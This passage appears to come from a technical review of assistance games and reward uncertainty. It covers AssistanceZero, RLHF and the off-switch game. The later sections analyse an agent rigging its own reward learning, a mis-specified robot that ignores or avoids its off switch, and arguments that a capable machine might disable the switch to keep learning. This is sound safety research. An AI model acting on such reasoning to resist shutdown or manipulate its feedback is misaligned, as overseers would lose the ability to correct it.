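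2. A robot that expects this expert, updates its belief accordingly and usually picks the best response.
3. A human who anticipates that robot and chooses actions partly for the response they will get.
4. A robot that expects this teaching human.

The real robot acts as the fourth player. Each player assumes that the robot will know θ from the next step on, so none of them has to plan over future beliefs.

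In one example, a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks, starting with two blocks already stacked. The goal is either to add two blocks at the side or to add one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places one block, then the robot places one. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

Suppose that the human wants both blocks at the side and places the first one there. A robot that expects an expert reasons that someone with this goal would certainly do that, while someone with the mixed goal would do it half the time. If $b$ is its prior for the side goal, its new belief is

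$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

At $b=0.2$ this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and completed the same wrong shape. When $b$ is below one third, no move the human makes at this point achieves the side goal, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

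The third imagined player can avoid this. A human with the mixed goal may start with either block, but the robot that expects an expert responds more reliably if they start on top, since only the mixed goal fits that move. If $b=0.2$ and the robot's own choices are noisily rational with $\beta=1$, starting on top is worth about 1.76 to this human and starting at the side about 1.32, so they start on top. A human with the side goal still prefers to start at the side, which is worth 0.68 to them, compared with −0.24 for starting on top. A robot that expects the third player can therefore be certain that a first block at the side means the side goal.

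Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these policies are optimal for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have its own best first actions, shared with no other goal. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much when the human uses those actions as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof is short because no pair can earn more than that total, and these policies reach it. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the policies about as fast as it could plan for a known goal.

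The conditions are strict and require the human to have at least as many actions as there are goals. The office supplies example doesn't meet this requirement, because θ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the human has only three actions. Teaching in that example also gives up some reward, such as 0.02 at $\theta=0.49$.

The real person also has to behave like the teaching human. In the block example with $b=0.2$, the chance of building the wrong shape depends on both players, and the figures below are for players who make no slips.

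| | Person acts as an isolated expert | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects an expert | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects a teacher | 40% | 0% |

An isolated expert with the mixed goal puts the first block at the side half the time. When that happens, a robot that expects a teacher wrongly concludes that the expert wants both blocks there. This robot works better with a teacher than the other robots do, but worse with an expert.

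Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it is still the better design because it makes the robot respond more to the person's actions, even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate. They call this robot *corrigible*, meaning here that the person always has some action that gets the robot to build what they want. Someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start on top next time. If the robot expects an expert, a person who wants both blocks at the side can't learn how to get them, because neither first move works.

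## Learning the reward first, or while acting

The robot in the block-building game infers which shape its partner wants while helping to build it. Most systems that learn a reward function separate learning from acting. In *two-phase reward learning*, the designer first fits a reward model to demonstrations, comparisons or other evidence, and the agent then optimises that model as if it were the true reward. In the second phase θ is no longer hidden, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function and has no reason to ask a question or wait for a reply. In *assistance*, θ stays hidden for the whole task, and the agent uses a single policy to decide when to act, ask or wait.

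An invented variant of the kitchen example, in which dinner takes two steps, shows how valuable this can be. The robot chops onions, which both dishes need, and then cooks either A or B. It initially assigns equal probability to each being the right dish, and the rewards are again +1 for the right dish and −1 for the wrong one. The person is on the phone but will name a dish by the end of the first step, at no penalty to the robot. The reply is right 80% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9.

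| Design | What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reward at the start | Picks a dish, chops, cooks it | 0 |
| Wait for the reply, then fix the reward | Waits, chops, cooks the dish named | 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49 |
| Keep θ hidden throughout | Chops, hears the reply, cooks the dish named | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

The third robot does best because chopping onions is useful whichever dish the person wants. The first robot chops them too, but it ignores the reply.

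Two-phase learning loses nothing if all the useful learning comes before the useful acting. In the original kitchen, serving ended the task, so a robot that asked until one dish led by two replies, and then treated that dish as the right one, would earn the full 0.588. But to choose this stopping point, the robot must consider how it will use the answers. If the first phase aims only for an accurate reward model, a robot with no oven might ask about bread it can't bake.

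Learning the reward first can also be harder for the person. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the person is least certain what information would help the agent.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model assistance as a *hidden-goal MDP*. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite set and then takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which doesn't have to be a good one.

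The goal here is like the hidden parameter in a hidden-parameter MDP. Once it is fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP in which the person's reactions are part of how the world responds to the assistant's actions.

Shah and colleagues extended this treatment to the assistance game in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They showed that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call an assistance POMDP. Suppose the person takes action $a_H$ with probability $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$. Then

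$$P(s',a_H\mid s,\theta,a_R)=\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R).$$

The robot sees the next state $s'$ and the person's action $a_H$. Only the probability of $a_H$ depends directly on the reward parameter θ, so the person's policy is the observation model. Modeling the person this way avoids having to coordinate two players, but it rules out teaching that adapts to the robot's belief.

Finding the best response can still be very hard. Fern and colleagues prove that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic, whereas general POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete. In the hidden-goal case, the randomness comes from the person's choices. In the proof, the hidden goal is one clause of a logical formula. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the assistant earns a reward if the clause comes out true.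 The person sets their variables at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the end.

Since real people's actions usually reveal more than that, Fern and colleagues also study an easier model in which the person is competent, help never does harm, and the assistant earns a bonus of 1 whenever it correctly prepares the person's next action. They show that a short-sighted rule does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal, with an expected loss of at most the entropy of the goal distribution. To see why, suppose the goal determines everything the person does and the assistant always prepares the most likely next action. When the assistant is wrong, the action the person took had a probability of at most one half, so seeing it at least doubles the probability of the true goal. With 16 equally likely goals, the assistant can be wrong at most four times.

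In practice, the assistant must also learn the person's policy. Fern and colleagues start from a prior that favours nearly optimal policies and update it as the person acts. They tested the approach with people in two game-like tasks, and on a tool that offers shortcuts to computer folders. The assistants substantially reduced people's work, although Fern and colleagues concede that simpler, special-purpose programs could have handled the same tasks.

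### How language models learn from feedback

Developers of language models mostly use the two-phase approach, in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. The developer first trains the model to imitate expert responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, then fits a reward model to people's comparisons and trains the language model to score highly on it.

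Many methods also penalise the language model for moving away from the model $\pi_0$ it started as. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times a standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\lambda\bigr).$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\lambda=0.5$. The trained model then gives the better answer 88% of the time. The other 12% comes entirely from the penalty, not from doubt about what the user wants, and would be the same if the developer knew for certain that the scores were right.

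This kind of training lets the model use evidence about the user, because the prompt includes the conversation so far and the model can respond differently after different replies. But the reward model is a single best fit, so training discards the developer's uncertainty about it unless the developer uses a method described earlier, such as training several reward models.

Training also discards uncertainty about what the individual user wants, which more data from other people can't resolve. Suppose 60% of people who ask how to mend a bicycle want detailed steps and 40% want a short answer. The kind of answer they want is worth 1 to them, and the other kind −1. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns that detailed answers win 60% of the time and scores them about 0.41 higher than short ones. A language model that maximises this score gives everyone detailed steps, which is worth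 0.2 on average. If it could ask each user which kind they wanted, at a penalty of 0.1, and they answered truthfully, the average would be 0.9.

The reward model will score a clarifying question higher than an answer only if the people who made the comparisons preferred the question. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, these people compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, which discourages clarifying questions. Someone who imagined the rest of the conversation might still prefer a question, so developers could reduce the problem by collecting comparisons differently.

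### A shared building site

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance on a much larger problem than the recipes and office supplies of earlier work. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks, and only the person can see the plan. The site has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are over 20,000 possible actions and more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Correctly placing or breaking a block gives both players a reward of 1, and a mistake gives −1. The plans are houses that people built for an earlier study, and the test houses did not appear in training.

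The assistant can help in some ways without knowing much about the plan. For example, once the person has dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. It needs much more specific information to add decorations.

No computer can store a separate probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses, so the assistant uses a neural network that predicts the block type at each position, which takes about 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block, since that depends on only one position. They don't record which features go together, such as two matching towers. But the network makes new predictions from the whole history after every action, so a block in one tower can still change the predictions for the other.

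The method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game. In the building task, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero's network has to predict both. To choose an action, the assistant repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the current history, simulate an action that has looked valuable so far or that it has rarely tried.
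2. Draw the person's action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Continue until it reaches a history that it has not simulated before. Estimate the value of going on from there, and use that to revise the values of the actions that led to it.

The assistant treats the two players' actions differently when it averages the reward. The person's action is evidence about the plan, so the assistant scores it using the predictions it makes after seeing that action. The assistant chooses its own action without seeing the plan, so that action gives it no new evidence, and it can use the predictions it made before acting.

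During training, the assistant works with a simulated person on houses whose plans are stored in the program, so the network can learn to predict plans by comparing its predictions with the actual plans. In effect, the training houses are the assistant's prior.

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without simulating future steps. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses built with a simulated person.

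| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn both what the plan is and how to act on it from the same noisy rewards, which also depend on the person's actions. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best version was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the problem and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

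AssistanceZero did just as well when it stopped simulating ahead after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during use. But it needed memory, even though the current state shows which player last changed each position. In a separate comparison, removing the network's memory reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to about zero.

### Simulated builders and real ones

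All of these results depend on the model used to simulate the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant, and used the recordings to test eight models of human behaviour. Two of the models maximised reward, one of them in a way that approximates noisily rational choice. Both predicted people's actions badly and completed at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the real people. The model that predicted actions best learned purely by imitation, but its small errors accumulated, and it completed only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and completed 75%.

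Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when paired with other simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model from then on. This model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant. The experiment tests assistance for someone with a fixed policy, not the two-sided teaching of the full game.

They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a language model. It first learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, from 10,000 simulated sessions, and then learned to imitate the human assistant in the recordings. This assistant built 2.9% of the house and saved the simulated person about four of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 66.

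This comparison doesn't show that assistance beats learning from human feedback, because the rival assistant went through only the first stage of that process. Laidlaw and colleagues found the later stages hard to apply because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear how to judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The two assistants also had very different training. The rival imitated nine sessions of expert assistance, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated steps on houses with known plans.

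The study with real people is better evidence that the assistant is useful. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an expert human, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

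Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. It did so because a broken block is much more probable under plans with lower walls, not because anyone had programmed a rule about corrections.

### Steering the evidence

An agent that learns while it acts can affect the evidence it receives. Whether it can gain by biasing that evidence depends on how the designer defines the agent's objective.

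Suppose that θ is fixed and the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Before it takes an action $a$, its average belief after the next observation must equal its present one:

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,b_{o,a}(\theta)=\sum_o P(o\mid \theta,a)\,b(\theta)=b(\theta).$$

In the original kitchen, the first question moves the belief in dish A to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. A leading question that always gets the answer "A" leaves the belief at 0.5. The robot can choose how much to learn, but it can't expect to move its belief towards the dish that is easier to cook.

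Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents with a different objective. A learning rule assigns probabilities to reward functions at the end of each history $h$, and the agent scores the history by those reward functions. The value of a policy is then

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

The agent's actions now affect both the outcome and the reward function used to evaluate it. In one example, a child choosing between banking and medicine will ask one parent and adopt the career that parent recommends. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because banking is easier to do well in. The child already knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor". Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function.

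| Choice | Banker's reward | Doctor's reward | Adopted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks their mother, although asking their father would give 1 more reward under both reward functions. The child also learns nothing by asking, because they already knew what each parent would say. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning rule *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function. They prove that, for any riggable rule, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent, like the child, to make a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function.

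They also tested simple learning agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step loses 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. The rule gave each career a probability of one half until the agent asked, so taking the money without asking scored 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which the agent would have adopted after asking, taking the money was worth −0.1, and going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

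An agent can manipulate some rules for learning the reward even if it can't change the expected reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

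Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A learning rule is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment that the agent can't change determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent only gathers evidence about those facts. The hidden-parameter model meets this condition because θ is fixed before the agent acts. In the chess example, the agent's action helps determine which reward function is correct, so the condition fails.

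A designer can make any learning rule uninfluenceable by using the result it would have given if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from it about what they would have written. On the grid, an agent using this kind of rule always treated what the mother would say as correct. When each parent was equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, this agent earned 5.0 on average by asking her. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and estimated that its policy was worth 5.2, though it was worth only 2.45 by the mother's standard.

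The designer has to specify in advance what counts as asking the mother, which would be difficult outside a grid. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any learning process people can change while it runs will be riggable.

Even with the right objective, a robot can collect biased evidence if its observation model is wrong. Suppose the kitchen robot wrongly believes its leading question gets a correct answer 80% of the time. It prefers this question to the ordinary one because the penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The person says "A", and the robot serves dish A. It expects a reward of 0.55, but the true expected reward is −0.05. The result is the same as if the robot had been trying to influence the answer.

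In two-phase learning, an agent can't influence feedback that the designer collected before training it. But if people continue to rate its behaviour while it learns, its actions can affect the ratings that determine its reward.

### What assistance requires

AssistanceZero suggests that assistance can be feasible even when there are too many possible goals for exact planning. After training, the assistant could simulate about 20 futures per action in real time on a single graphics card. But AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a policy close to the best one, and training required a fast simulator, a large set of realistic goals and a way to score progress towards each.

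It also required a model of how people act in any situation the assistant might create, whereas two-phase learning from comparisons needs only a model of how people choose between two responses. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to supply such a model for language-model assistants. A developer would write descriptions of many tasks and prompt one language model to play a user who wants one of them done. The assistant would talk to this simulated user, and another language model, given the task description, would judge the result. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, and asking a question could raise its score later in the conversation. But the judge's score is itself a proxy reward, so the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

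The assistive bandit shows how a better model of the person can help. Chan and colleagues consider someone who is still learning what they like, and who most often requests the arm with the best average so far. If the robot usually pulls the arm the person has requested most, but keeps trying every arm less and less often without ever stopping, the person gets to try options they might have given up on too early, and the pair's average loss per round falls to zero. In a variant where the robot chooses between acting and letting the person act, the trained robot first explored for the person, then watched what they chose, and finally took over. A robot trained to help someone who already knew their preferences skipped the exploration.

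Lawrence Chan later criticised the work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks it is important to model people who are learning their own preferences, but suspects the setting was too simple to be interesting. The paper gave no practical way to build such a model into an algorithm, because it left the hard part to general-purpose reinforcement learning. He would have replaced many of the theorems and experiments with one simple application to data from real people.

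AssistanceZero partly addresses that criticism, since it learned from recordings of real people and then helped other people. But the game showed those people the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they didn't have to find out what they wanted while building it.

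## When uncertainty about reward makes an agent defer

The Minecraft player corrected the assistant by breaking an extra block, which gave it evidence about the plan. A person can correct a machine more bluntly by switching it off. A machine that maximises a known reward function has a reason to disable its off switch, because it gets no reward once it is off. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot uncertain about θ can have a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision to use it is also evidence about θ.

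### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The value of $U$ depends on θ, so the human knows it and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and leave the human no chance to intervene, which gives a reward of $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for a reward of $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

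Both players receive the same reward, as in any assistance game. A human who makes no mistakes allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ to the robot. That is never less than the value of acting, $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or of switching off, $0$. It is strictly more than both if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The gain is the value of information, since the robot learns the sign of $U$ from the human's decision before it acts.

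The argument has three premises: the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, the human's choice carries information about that, and the robot values only the human's reward. If the robot already knows the sign of $U$, it gains nothing by waiting. If the switch goes off at random, as it might in a lightning strike, the robot learns nothing about $U$ from it, and waiting is never better than the best of the other two options.

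A constructed example makes the conditions easy to compare. The action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth $0.6-0.4=0.2$. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)-0.4\,\varepsilon=0.6-\varepsilon.$$

The robot should therefore defer if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. (If it also received a private bonus of more than 1 for carrying out the action, it would act even with a perfect human, which is why the third premise matters.)

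| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − ε | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − ε | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 − ε | 0.05 |

With these stakes, the robot defers when the human is less likely to choose wrongly than the robot is to be wrong in acting. A noisily rational human with $\beta=1$ chooses wrongly 27% of the time here, so the robot defers if it is 60% confident that acting is right, but not if it is 80% confident.

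A robot keeps deferring at higher levels of confidence when the possible loss is larger. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −1, a robot that is 99.9% confident still defers to a human who errs less than about 9% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so it would be irresponsible to offer one. More generally, they consider a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

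$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to $U$. A correction is when the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the two terms are about 0.24 and 0.16 for a perfect human, so the robot waits. For a noisily rational human with $\beta=1$, they are about 0.18 and 0.30, so the robot acts.

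Even with a perfect human, the gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the robot learns. Halving $\sigma$ to 0.5 reduces it from about 0.083 to 0.004. A small penalty for consulting the human would then make the robot act without deferring, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results require feedback to carry no penalty.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

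### Disobeying a mistaken order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders instead of one decision about a switch. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The best robot treats the orders as evidence about θ and takes the action with the highest reward under its mean estimate of θ. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the human always orders the best action.

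Suppose a person with $\beta=1$ has asked for dish A three times, so the robot is 95% sure that they want A. They now ask for B. The robot's confidence that they want A falls to 88%, so it still serves A. If they still want A and asked for B by mistake, A is the right dish. If they have changed their mind, the robot is wrong, and its model cannot represent the change because it treats θ as fixed.

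In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it obeyed only the orders that were best for the human. A more error-prone human had more to gain from the robot, but it took longer to learn from them.

Those results assume that the robot's model is correct. If the model leaves out features the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. For instance, suppose the robot considers only two features, and its three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weights make the middle action strictly the best, so if the human orders that action because it is quieter, the robot will not obey. Hadfield-Menell adds that a robot with such gaps can keep making mistakes no matter how many orders it receives.

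Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest giving it a model that is too rich rather than too simple. They also suggest having it act on the single θ that makes the orders most probable. Such a robot obeys the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. Disagreement with people from the start is a sign that its model is missing something. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

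### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming mistake removes the incentive to defer. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

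The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Its prior over θ is correct, and it can even learn that θ is 1, but this only strengthens its preference for that action. The robot is faulty and $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the average reward. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so the human would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from continuing, so it continues. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action every time and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average.

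The hard-coded version also fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. The faulty robot avoids that situation because it expects the human to press the switch by mistake occasionally. The designers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot would shut down as well. They could instead give it a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, would then make the robot avoid it.

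The theorems about deference don't apply to this robot, because they assume it has the correct posterior. Carey chose the numbers to make the failure plain, so the example shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often. The objection is still serious, because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that keeps working when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

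Milli and colleagues proposed a check for bad models, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards if it predicted the human's orders badly. Carey describes a robot that passes this check but is still dangerous. It records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, and then performs the bad action forever.

According to *Human Control* (2023), nobody has yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

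### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that even without a programming error, reward uncertainty would not keep a very capable machine under control. This objection is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

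The off-switch game leaves out the option of refusing to be switched off, continuing to learn what the human wants, and then acting on what was learned. In the constructed example, suppose the robot disables the switch and questions the human instead, and the answers point to the wrong choice with probability $\delta$. This plan is worth $0.6-\delta$, compared with $0.6-\varepsilon$ for deferring. The robot keeps the switch only if the human's decision is at least as reliable as everything else it could find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information.

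A robot that expects to learn enough later also has a reason to protect itself now. It will maximise its mean reward as soon as it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky thinks that for any learning rule anyone can state today, this mean would be so far from what people want that maximising it would destroy everything they value. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine needs to ask people about the colour, but it has no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

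Russell replies that the machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. If its prior were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. He also points out that continuing to observe is itself an action. If the machine isn't sure that people would allow it, for example because it is blocking a railway line, it should propose to continue and wait for an answer.

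This last reply works if people decide well whether to switch the machine off. If they err often enough, the machine again has to compare $\varepsilon$ with $\delta$, and may do better by refusing to stop. Yudkowsky answers the rest by arguing that a correct learning rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to stop, which is different from one that people can stop. If the rule contained a mistake, the machine would resist attempts to correct it.

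Both sides accept that a machine with nothing left to learn from people has no reason to defer to them. Defenders of the model think this is right, because an agent with good reasons for its confidence should act. Russell rejects the critics' premise that the machine will end up confident and badly wrong. Yudkowsky rejects the premise that the machine will keep learning something from the human's choice at the switch that it can't learn otherwise, and he also doubts that its belief will settle near the truth. Carey's argument requires only an error in the model. Milli and colleagues accept the model but reject the assumption that people give the right orders. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Carey and Milli and colleagues as disagreeing about whether the resulting lack of deference is a bug or a feature.

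In the constructed example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the robot acts because it is 95% confident that the action is good. If that confidence is justified, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring would have been worth 0.85, so the human gains 0.05. If the true probability that the action is good is only 0.6, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring would have been worth 0.5, so the human loses 0.3. People can't distinguish the two cases by asking the robot how confident it is, because it would report 95% in both. If more than one in seven confident robots is overconfident in this way, people do better with a robot that always defers.

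Neth (2025) questions two further assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An AI agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

### When each side knows something

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that the robot should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

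In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human follows the same policy when the assistant waits, but now stops only code that would crash the computer.

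The assistant could also tell the human which kind of code it has. The human could then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell them all of it, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

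Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number has to stop the code on both 1.0 and 1.1, so the best assistant always waits. If the human sees the full number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33. More communication can have the same effect if it is still too limited to convey everything. A designer who measures safety by how often the assistant waits could therefore reject a change that helps the human.

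Such an assistant decides without the human when doing so raises the human's expected reward. Someone who wants an off switch as protection against a faulty assistant may still object, because these results assume that both players' models are correct. They also assume that there is only one decision and that getting feedback doesn't reduce the reward.

### Incomparable options and strict priorities

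Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the robot learns its belief. The human first sends a message containing choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot uses these to infer the human's utility function, then decides whether to make a new recipe, do nothing or defer. An earlier reformulation, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also allowed for irrational humans, but Benavoli and colleagues object that it modelled them as minimising their own utility. In the 2025 model, the human instead tends to confuse options of similar value.

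With such a human, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it represents its own uncertainty. Otherwise it does better when it decides for itself, as in the constructed example, where a robot that is certain the action is good gets 1 by acting and $1-\varepsilon$ by deferring. This rules out a standard neural network that predicts a single utility for each option, however accurate it is. Representing uncertainty is not sufficient, since the robot may still trust the human too little to defer.

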